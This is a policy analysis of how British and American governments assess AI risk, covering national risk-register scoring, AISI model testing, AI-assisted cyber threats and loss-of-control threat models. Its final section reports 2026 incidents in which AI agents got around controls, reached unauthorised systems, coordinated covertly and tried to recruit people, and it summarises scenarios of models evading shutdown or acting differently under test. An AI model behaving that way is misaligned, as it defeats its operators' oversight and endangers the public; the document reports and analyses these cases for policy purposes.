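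The State Department did not answer TIME's question about whether the bureau had added AI to its list. Some of Gladstone's milder ideas appeared in later policy. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 prioritizes testing models, assessing national security risks and researching how AI systems work internally, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policy. These proposals were common by then, and there is no evidence that they came from Gladstone. The government was far from adopting a legal limit on training, as the plan's title, "Winning the Race", shows.

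### Does competition crowd out accidents?

Governments' worry about losing to their rivals may partly explain why these documents say so little about AI accidents, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The White House strategy gives little space to any danger that doesn't come from an adversary. It does not discuss pandemics, and it mentions natural disasters only once, in a sentence about infrastructure.

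Officials can also worry about strategic competition and AI's risks at the same time. In October 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, described "an age of strategic competition" and announced the first American national security strategy for both using AI's power and managing its risks.

Competition does not seem to have driven out concern about accidents, even in President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, which replaced Biden's. Trump blamed earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but he still required all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He also told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. Of the memorandum's eleven orders with a deadline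 of 90 or 120 days, four deal mainly with rules, testing or risk management. Most of the others concern computing, staff, data and faster purchasing.

Trump ordered agencies to prioritise research on "steerability", which means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This is close to what AI researchers call alignment.

Competition therefore seems to narrow official concern about accidents without removing it. Commanders have their own reason to want AI that obeys orders, since a weapon that malfunctions in battle helps the enemy. The memorandum covers systems the government uses for national security, but not commercial models that harm the public or escape from a company's computers.

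When officials talk about "control" of AI, they can also mean control over who owns and commands the technology, rather than human control over a machine. Trump wanted to make sure that no company or adversary could switch off or alter an AI system on which American forces depended. Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* reports that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, warned that countries that fail to master AI risk losing control of their security and economic future. A government could fully secure this kind of control and still have an AI system that ignored its instructions.

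New AI capabilities have made the danger seem less distant. In the UK Government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister said Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself during testing. He announced no new ranking for AI. He responded with closer cooperation between government and industry, with the AI Security Institute testing the model.

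Trump's memorandum defines "AI incident response", which includes preparing for and recovering from unintentional malfunctions. But the term appears nowhere else in the public text, so no agency has a published order to do it. The classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may contain such an order.

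## Which government bodies assess AI risk, and does their evidence reach the national ranking?

Several British government bodies assess parts of the risk from AI, but none is clearly responsible for all of it. AI has no score of its own in the national ranking, though the bodies' findings probably reach the officials who score cyber attacks and biological threats. Nobody outside government can trace a test of an AI model to a particular score.

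### Who does what in Britain

The Cabinet Office runs the NSRA but leaves most of the scoring to other departments. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) calls this a "lead government department" model. The department that handles a subject day to day is also responsible for the risks in that subject. Expert panels challenge the department's scores, and each panel has an independent chair.

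A department that wanted to know how AI affects one of its risks could draw on at least four sources:

| Source | Work on AI | What a risk owner could learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests the most advanced models | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold |
| National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Assesses cyber threats | How attackers work and where British systems are weak |
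| MI5 and other intelligence bodies | Assess hostile groups and states | Whether anyone intends to use AI in an attack |
| Government Office for Science | Writes scenarios and helped develop the method for chronic risks | How AI might affect the country over several years |

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, who said in an April 2026 answer published by Parallel Parliament that its role is to build an evidence base to inform government decisions. In February 2025, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security", saying this better reflected the work it had always done. Its partners in government include the defence laboratory. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release.

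In July 2026, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for the future of AI. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, describes them as a way to make policies more robust. A department can use them to check whether its plans would work in all five futures, but it would need another source for the likelihood of an attack in the next two years.

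### Who holds the AI brief now

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology led on AI and kept the government's AI risk register. In February, a minister said in an answer published by Parallel Parliament that the register covered "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", from defence to the economy and society. The government has not published the register, so it is unclear whether it gives likelihoods, whether it uses the same scales as the NSRA, or how often the department updated it.

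Andy Burnham abolished the department in his first week as prime minister. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the business department now handles AI adoption and preparedness, along with frontier technologies, while the culture department oversees the government's AI incubator.

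The AI risk register is not on the official list of changes. The Cabinet Office most likely holds it now, since it has the strategy and the model testers, but the government has not confirmed this. If it does, the people who maintain the register now work in the same department as those who test models and those who run the NSRA, and they should all be able to share evidence more easily than before July.

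Burnham also created an AI Taskforce. Its remit is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The remit does not include assessing risk, but by October Narayan was saying that the Taskforce led the government's wider work on AI's benefits and dangers.

The AI Taskforce has a complicated chain of command. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports to the prime minister, but the Taskforce itself reports to Narayan, the AI minister, and to the head of the civil service. Narayan and Ollie Ilott, a senior official, are both supposed to "lead" it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). On 30 November, Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

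### From a model test to a likelihood score

Suppose AISI finds that a new model can help an unskilled person break into a water company's control system. The risk owner learns from this result about the attackers' capability, but not about their intent or the target's vulnerability. The National Cyber Security Centre may know how many water companies have the weakness that the model exploited, and MI5 may know whether anyone wants to attack them.

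MI5 has some evidence of intent to misuse AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites an October speech in which MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

The risk owner still has to turn all this into a percentage. If attackers make N independent attempts during the assessment period and each has a chance s of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^N. A model test can help experts estimate s, but not N.

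Take an invented case in which AI doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 1% to 2%:

| Attempts in two years | Chance of a successful attack without AI | With AI | Change in likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.0% | None (stays at 3) |
| 4 | 3.9% | 7.8% | From 3 to 4 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | None (stays at 4) |

AI has nearly doubled the danger in every row, but the score changes in only one because the bands on the British scale are so wide. An unchanged score is therefore poor evidence that officials ignored AISI. AI could also increase the number of attempts, because people who previously lacked the skill might now try, and testing the model would not measure that either.

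Test conditions add more uncertainty. A model may succeed on a laboratory copy of a computer network but fail on a real one that staff are monitoring. But a short test may also underestimate what criminals could do, because they have months to experiment and can combine several tools.

The government has also not defined acceptable harm or risk thresholds for AI, which the Commons committee listed first among ten gaps in British AI policy. So AISI can report that a model has become better at hacking, but officials have no agreed point at which that finding requires a new assessment.

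An accident caused by an AI system is harder to score than an attack because there is no attacker whose intentions assessors could study. They would want to know how many such systems are in use, how often they go wrong and how often people catch the mistake in time. Companies have no general duty to report AI incidents, which the committee also identified as a gap. But ministers are considering how to collect near-miss reports as part of their autumn 2026 measures on AI agents.

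### Testing depends on permission

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories. In 2026 that goodwill did not always secure prompt access. In July the chair of a Commons committee told Narayan that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models "in recent weeks", according to a transcript published by the UK Parliament.

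The dispute became public in September. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model to AISI.

The Trump administration then dropped its request that developers withhold models from AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI had kept its access after talks with the companies and the US government. He said AISI was testing the latest generation of models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

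These interruptions matter for the NSRA because officials now revise risk assessments when new evidence appears. If AISI cannot test a model, officials may have no new evidence, and the old score stays in place when it most needs checking. They could use the developer's own results, but the developer has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

A law could fix part of this. In response to an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but this was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. In November 2026 the Commons committee was still calling for legal powers of access, and pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

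### Who sees the results

The NSRA is classified for good reason, since a detailed account of how AI could help someone attack the water supply would be useful to an attacker. But secrecy prevents outside experts from checking whether a department has misunderstood a test result or used an outdated one. The independent panels offer some protection against such mistakes, but only if their members have the clearance and technical knowledge to question the evidence.

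A parliamentary committee has struggled to get a meeting with AISI. In a letter to AISI's director on 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it then was, complained that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and received no confirmation until that week. The date AISI offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

Prime Minister Burnham has had better access to evidence from the AI Security Institute (AISI). On 29 November AISI (2026) sent him a four-page letter about the growing risks, and he had it published the next day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that conversations with AISI and company leaders had persuaded him that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. This is the clearest public example of AISI's evidence influencing a senior decision-maker. AISI briefed him directly, months after the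 2026 register came out, and this led to diplomacy and a new committee. Burnham did not announce a change to the register.

### The American testing centre

The United States has a similar body in its Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main contact in government for testing and asked it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, particularly through cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was to work on these with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

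CAISI, as Lutnick set it up, relied on voluntary agreements with developers, much as AISI does, and had no power to block a release. But the September dispute suggests that a government's influence over testing does not depend on formal powers alone. American officials could disrupt British testing with a request to companies based in the United States, an option British officials do not have.

CAISI's results also have no obvious place in a national ranking, because the next comparison required by Congress is years away and the risk register that President Trump ordered may not be finished. The annual threat assessment could use the centre's results much sooner, but without percentages readers could not tell how much a test had changed the agencies' judgement.

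### A shared scientific review

Governments without a testing institute can turn to the International AI Safety Report, a review of published research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how to reduce them. Yoshua Bengio leads it, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

The review helps risk assessors mainly by bringing together evidence from many countries and explaining where experts disagree. A Swiss or Dutch official could use it to write an AI scenario without access to an unreleased model. But the review does not compare AI with floods or pandemics, and it cannot include results that governments keep secret. An assessor would still have to estimate how likely the scenario is in a particular country.

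British ministers certainly know about the international review, since Kyle (2025) sent the final text of its first edition to the chair of the Commons science committee in January 2025. But this does not show whether any department used it to score a risk. The Chronic Risks Analysis still left out loss of control, which the review covers.

### One owner or many?

The Cabinet Office justifies dividing responsibility by saying that its lead-department model puts those with "the most relevant expertise, relationships and levers" in charge. For example, health officials know what happens when a hospital's computers fail, while an AI specialist may not. The government made a similar case for breaking up the technology department, arguing that technology is part of all industry, culture and public services rather than a separate sector. The old arrangement also had problems. Ball quotes Gavin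 Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, a think tank, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on important policies.

Ball suggests that Burnham may have spread AI policy "so thinly that no one is able to grasp it", and finds it unclear how much of the work the AI minister would oversee. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told him that people in the field would have to speak to three times as many officials.

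The critics have their strongest case where one AI failure could cause several emergencies at once. If hospitals, banks and power companies all used the same model and an update made it unreliable, each department's share of the failure could look manageable even if the combined failure was not. The same could happen with the EU's separate national assessments.

The lead-department model can work here in principle. The health department leads on pandemics even though they also close schools and disrupt transport. The government could appoint a lead department for AI in the same way and leave hospitals, banks and power stations with the departments that know them. The Cabinet Office is the obvious candidate now that it has AISI and the AI strategy. It would then be scoring a risk it leads on in a process it also runs, so the independent panels would need the authority to overrule it.

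## How is AI counted inside cyber, biological and disinformation risks?

The UK government gives AI no score of its own but expects it to change the scores of dangers already in the register. It treats AI as a tool that lets a hacker, terrorist or propagandist work faster, do more, or succeed with less skill. So far, the published scores show little sign of AI's effect. Serious cyber attacks have the same scores as in 2023, and the likelihood score for a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack has probably fallen.

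### The judgement of 2023

In its 2023 paper *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, the UK government judged that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones" up to 2025. It expected some threats to grow sharply in speed and scale, starting with hacking and fraud, and thought that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge.

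The judgement has held up well in cyber security. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the danger is growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because old flaws are easier to find (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, similarly expected AI to intensify existing threats rather than replace them with entirely new ones, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

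However, officials in 2023 looked only about 18 months ahead and left out military uses. They chose the short horizon because the technology was changing quickly, and they did not claim their judgement would hold in 2026 or later. Risk owners still make much the same assumption.

The judgement is also hard to disprove, because almost any harm can be classed as an old one if the category is broad enough. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. An official could class that as ordinary hacking, or as something new because software rather than a criminal broke in.

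### From a software flaw to a cyber score

British assessors judge an attack by the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates AI as unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. AI should therefore raise a cyber risk score mainly through capability and vulnerability.

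The process often starts when somebody uses AI to find a flaw in widely used software. Once the developer issues a fix, attackers know about the flaw too, and any organisation that has not installed the fix is exposed. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) states that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has already shrunk to days, and that AI will almost certainly reduce it further. It expresses particular concern about the equipment that controls physical machinery, which often has weaker security.

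AI could increase cyber risk more by helping people find more flaws than by helping attackers exploit each one faster. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a water company takes 30 days to install each fix and attackers need 5 days to exploit a newly announced flaw. Each flaw exposes the company for 25 days, so four serious flaws a year expose it for 100 days if the periods don't overlap. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the total rises only to 116 days. If AI also doubles the number of flaws found, the total rises to 232 days.

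The large number of newly found flaws therefore matters more here than the attackers' extra speed. If the company installed fixes within 10 days, its exposure would fall to 72 days, less than before AI. Finding and fixing a flaw also removes a weakness that a hostile state might have been exploiting in secret, a benefit the example leaves out.

Horne said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had already told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", Computer Weekly reported. Some old equipment will be hard to protect. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology across critical infrastructure,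 according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

### Have the attacks followed?

In September 2026 Martin reported record patching without a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August and rated 80 of them nationally significant (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Most of the successful attacks relied on known flaws, stolen login details or tricking people.

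By 24 November the NCSC had announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Hackers were using software, originally designed for testing an organisation's own defences, that lets AI agents carry out an attack. NCSC staff added that none of the weaknesses was new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing they could not already get. This fits the amplifier idea closely. But attacks overall may not have risen as much, because some hackers may have switched to AI from other tools.

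The NCSC's expectations have also changed quickly. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mostly with researching targets and creating deceptive messages, and assumed no major breakthrough in AI over the following two years. By May 2025 it considered finding software flaws the most important use, but still thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027.

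That forecast now looks too cautious. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Success on a test network does not prove that AI could do the same to a real company, but the result led the NCSC to warn that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. The scores in the 2026 register are only a little newer, since the government published them in July, before both the test result and the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

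Those scores have not changed since 2023. In that year's edition, cyber attacks on infrastructure had an impact score of 3, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, and Professional Security quoted an industry commentator who gave the likelihood as 5–25%. In 2026, the general cyber entry and the new entries on data, water and police systems all have the same scores.

The NCSC considers it "highly likely", or roughly 80–90% on the scale British analysts use, that criminals or other attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The register puts the chance of a serious cyber attack on the water supply at 5–25% over two years. Both figures can be right because they describe different events. Any ransomware attack using AI-powered malware on any part of the infrastructure would fulfil the NCSC's forecast, even if it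 only locked a billing office. In the register's scenario, according to Infosecurity Magazine, a water company loses control of its systems and may need months to recover.

Officials also disagree about how much AI will help defenders. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In its November annual review, the centre expected the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, because they own their systems and can change them, but said this would take investment and discipline. The two views are compatible if the advantage arrives late, in which case a risk owner working with a two-year period should give more weight to Chismon's. There is some evidence that AI can help defenders. Martin reports that a government pilot using AI to search official networks found hundreds of potential security problems.

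### Chemical and biological attacks

In 2023, officials thought generative AI could help violent groups gather knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and radiological attacks. AI companies were building safeguards of varying effectiveness. Attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and officials expected their dependence on physical supply chains to remain an obstacle. But officials warned that the barriers had been falling for some time and that AI could speed this up.

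If AI helps with only one obstacle, the others limit how much it can raise the overall danger. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of acquiring the knowledge it needs, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of doing the practical work. If these are independent, its chance of success is 0.5%. If AI guaranteed the knowledge, that chance would rise only to 1%. The danger could grow much more if AI also helped with the practical work or encouraged more groups to try.

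The published score has probably moved in the opposite direction. An earlier register put the likelihood of a large attack at 1–5%, according to The Record, and the 2025 edition used the same band. In the 2026 matrix, the attack no longer shares a square with a national power outage. It now shares one with a civil nuclear accident, which was rated at under 0.2% in 2025. The simplest explanation is that officials cut the attack's likelihood to under 0.2% and did not change the scores for the outage or the nuclear accident.

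The UK government says only that further evidence on likelihood and impact has strengthened several of its assessments of terrorist and state threats. The entry's score could fall even if AI had made a biological attack more likely, because the entry gives one combined score for four kinds of weapon, and new intelligence could have made attacks with the others look less likely.

### Disinformation and interference in democracy

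According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new entry on interference in the democratic process covers attacks on election infrastructure, a worsening online information space, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material, and foreign involvement in any of these. AI could help with most of them, for instance by finding a way into a party's email or producing fake recordings. But the entry has a single likelihood score, so readers cannot tell how much AI-generated persuasion contributes to the risk.

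In 2023, officials thought political risks from AI would become as significant as digital ones by 2025, and that AI-made media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. But the amount of content is a poor measure of its influence, because people ignore most of what they see online.

The UK government also noted in 2023 that AI tools had already proved able to persuade people on political issues, and could make disinformation more persuasive, frequent and precisely targeted. The effect on opinion may depend on how people encounter the AI's arguments. For example, someone who chooses to discuss politics with a chatbot can raise objections and get answers, while someone scrolling past an AI-written comment may barely read it.

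A foreign influence campaign that relies on fake comments might therefore have little effect on each person. A chatbot that argues openly and hides only who runs it might work better, but the campaign would have to get voters to talk to it at length. Even a small shift could matter in a close election, although changing someone's opinion of one policy may not change their vote.

Fake material can also do harm without persuading anyone. Officials worried in 2023 that it would make people distrust genuine information and public institutions. This damage builds up slowly, so it fits the government's definition of a chronic risk better than it fits an entry about an emergency. A risk owner can include it in the interference score only to the extent that it makes a specific incident, such as a disputed election result, more likely or more harmful.

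### When a greater danger changes the score

Because the likelihood bands are wide, a large increase in likelihood can leave a risk's score unchanged while a smaller one raises it. If AI doubles the likelihood of one attack from 3% to 6% over two years, the attack moves from the 1–5% band to the 5–25% band, and its score rises from 3 to 4. If AI quadruples the likelihood of another attack from 6% to 24%, that attack stays in the 5–25% band and its score stays at 4.

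If each attack would kill 100 people, AI adds 3 expected deaths in the case where the score rises and 18 in the case where it doesn't. In the second case, AI accounts for three-quarters of the 24% likelihood, but the risk's position on the matrix doesn't change.

How often an increase in likelihood changes a risk's score depends on where risks start within their bands. Between 0.2% and 25%, the top of each band is five times its bottom. If a risk is equally likely to start anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, multiplying its likelihood by m has a log m / log 5 chance of moving it into a higher band, for any m up to 5. Doubling the likelihood would then change the score about 43% of the time, and quadrupling it about 86% of the time. No increase can change the score of a risk whose likelihood is already above 25%.

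Behind the unchanged cyber scores, the likelihood of a serious attack could therefore have stayed the same since 2023 or risen several times over.

### What the approach gets right and what it hides

The best argument for counting AI this way is that it avoids double counting. If the register had separate entries for cyber attacks and AI, an AI-assisted attack on a hospital would belong in both, and anyone adding up the risks would count the same patients twice. The approach also uses existing emergency plans, since people without drinking water need tankers whether or not the hacker used AI. And it requires risk owners to explain which step of an attack AI makes easier.

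Counting AI only inside individual risks hides its total effect. If ten independent attack scenarios each have a 2% chance of happening over two years, and AI raises each to 3%, no score changes because both figures are in the same likelihood band. But the chance of at least one attack rises from about 18% to 26%. No department sees that increase in its own entry, yet it could justify spending on AI safeguards that no single entry would.

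Emergencies that coincide are an even bigger problem. In the same example, making each attack 50% more likely more than doubles the chance of two or more attacks, from 1.6% to 3.5%. This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent. In practice, attackers could use the same model to exploit the same flaw in several services at once, which would raise the chance of multiple emergencies above these figures.

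Officials expected in 2023 that AI risks would compound one another, and the UK government's guide to the 2026 register advises organisations to check whether their plans would work if, say, power and water failed together. But each entry on the matrix has its own likelihood, and readers cannot work out from these how likely several are to happen at once.

The government could correct part of this without giving AI its own entry. Risk owners already have to provide evidence of how AI affects their risks, so they could also estimate how likely each risk is with and without AI. The Cabinet Office could then publish the combined difference for a group of risks, which would reveal little about any one target. The estimates would be rough, but they would show whether AI's contribution was growing between editions.

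Adjusted scores for cyber, biological and disinformation risks would cover only harms that AI makes worse. If an AI system caused a disaster with no human attacker behind it, officials might have no existing score to adjust.

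## Do official assessments include AI escaping human control?

Official papers about AI include the risk of it escaping human control, but the published national rankings do not. In 2023 the British government discussed loss of control as a remote possibility in a paper labelled "not a statement of government policy". By October 2026 ministers were naming it as a risk to hospitals and utilities, and British and American officials were preparing for incidents in which AI agents do harmful things that nobody asked for. The UK's risk register still has no scenario of this kind, although an MP asked in February about adding one, in a question published by Parallel Parliament.

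### A remote possibility in 2023

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, by the Government Office for Science, lists "loss of human control and oversight, with an autonomous model then taking harmful actions" as one of eight kinds of risk from future systems. The office consulted more than 50 experts for the paper between April and September 2023.

Two of the office's five scenarios for 2030 come close to AI escaping human control. In one, developers combine open-source tools into agents that plan their own work. The agents sometimes hijack data and computing power to help them finish a task, and some users cause accidents this way. In the other, "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company launches a system that can do almost any mental task. It passes the agreed safety checks, but the evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Some researchers fear that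 it could improve itself until nobody can control it. This second scenario ends before any disaster, so it describes no casualties or failed services for emergency planners to prepare for.

The office also set out what would have to happen before AI could threaten humanity's existence. A model would need control over systems with major effects, such as weapons or finance, either because people handed it over or because the model acquired it. It would then have to manipulate those systems while defeating attempts to stop it. The office described three routes to such a catastrophe:

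- A self-improving system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or shutdown.
- One company's model comes to control many key systems, or to underlie the models that do, and then fails.
- People give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend on it irreversibly.

Only the first route requires a machine that resists its operators. The other two could follow from commercial competition and convenience.

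The office concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, but reported that many experts saw "very low likelihood and few plausible routes". It did not say how many experts held this view or what probability they had in mind. Their doubts were about a threat to humanity's survival, which is far harder to endanger than a hospital's computer network, so they are not evidence that these experts thought a smaller loss of control unlikely. The AI agents of the time also had limited abilities, and officials noted that AutoGPT, one of the best known, often got stuck in a loop.

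### From scenarios to security advice

Over the next two years, the term "loss of control" spread into laws and official codes. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found it in a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* said policymakers still had no shared understanding of what the term meant in practice.

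In 2024, RAND researchers found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humans within 30 years. A year later, another RAND team was more worried, though about a broader danger. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) defined loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They considered this "increasingly plausible" because researchers had seen early signs of deception, self-preservation and self-copying in advanced models.

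Cyber security agencies took up the subject in 2026. On 1 May CISA (2026), the American agency that protects critical infrastructure, published advice on AI agents with partners in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The advice covers five categories of risk, including "behavior risks", according to ExecutiveGov. In August Britain's NCSC warned that agents can do things their users never approved. It told organisations to limit agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). This is sensible advice for organisations that use agents, but it is much less help to those, such as hospitals, that have to deal with someone else's agent.

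### The incidents of summer 2026

A parliamentary committee wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask about several OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) gave Parliament the government's account of that summer's incidents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported cases in which AI agents, left to work on an assigned task for hours or days, acted in ways their operators had not anticipated. The agents got around technical controls, gained access to real systems they were not meant to reach, and communicated with other agents through unintended channels. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. Some agents also tried to get people to act for them in the real world.

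Narayan said in mitigation that all the incidents began in testing or development, where researchers were deliberately looking for the limits of what the models could do. Some testers had reduced the safeguards for that purpose, and AISI had intentionally given its agents internet access. Other testers had made mistakes in setting up the environment or had set tasks that could not be completed as instructed. Some had told models that they were in a simulation, and the models kept acting as if this were true after reaching the real internet. Narayan said that existing best practice, combined with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

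He also said that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions, so compliance with the existing rules was not enough. The two statements are compatible if the standards require less than best practice, or if he meant the organisations whose systems the agents reached, since good security at one organisation cannot make up for poor containment at another.

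The minister's account can be set against the abilities that the experts of 2023 thought would make an existential catastrophe more likely:

| Ability that worried experts in 2023 | The government's account in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Acting autonomously | Agents worked for hours or days with little or no further instruction |
| Cooperating with other capable AI systems | Hundreds of agents coordinated in one case |
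| Evading human oversight or shutdown | Agents got around controls; no mention of any that operators were unable to stop |
| Recognising a test and behaving differently | In some cases the opposite: models treated the real internet as a simulation |
| Improving themselves | Not mentioned |

The abilities in the first two rows already exist. The third row is less clear. If loss of control means that people cannot readily regain it, these incidents probably do not qualify, and AISI stopped all the relevant work once it had detected its own incident. They were still failures of control, and coordination that lasted for days suggests that at least one operator was slow to notice or respond.

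In its scenarios, the Government Office for Science raised the concern that a model might recognise a test and hide its dangerous traits. The fourth row shows that a model can also do damage by mistaking reality for a test, without trying to deceive anyone.

Narayan told Parliament that if AI's capabilities advance faster than the techniques for securing, controlling and directing it, the result could be "a significant risk to public safety and national security". He did not estimate the likelihood or the harm, so officials could not use his statement to place the risk on the matrix.

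### The British response

The September statement included £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say how the money would be divided. Flood and pandemic responders already have years of practice, but the government was starting to build its capability for AI agents after the first incidents had happened.

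The government announced its next set of measures on 12 October. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says essential services need better protection from "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The government promised to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to provide this protection. In July, parliamentarians had complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it", according to *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026).

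The NCSC and AISI are also working out how to respond to incidents involving agents. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Officials will look at how to identify and report near misses too, because stopping an agent in time can reveal a weakness before any harm is done.

Most of this is a promise to examine options. Narayan introduced the measures at Imperial College London in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), saying the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate, initially of four inspectors. The comparison supports spending on expertise as well as passing laws. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s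 ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced an extra £120 million for AISI, £165 million for AI biosecurity, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. None of this money is specifically for stopping an agent that has escaped control, although AISI's research should help.

SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reported on 5 December that a British intelligence chief had warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI. She urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and keep humans involved in all key decisions.

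### The American incident guidance

Four days after the British measures, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice for companies that train and test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for systems that other governments call AI. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) described it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test models. China had issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services a year earlier, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

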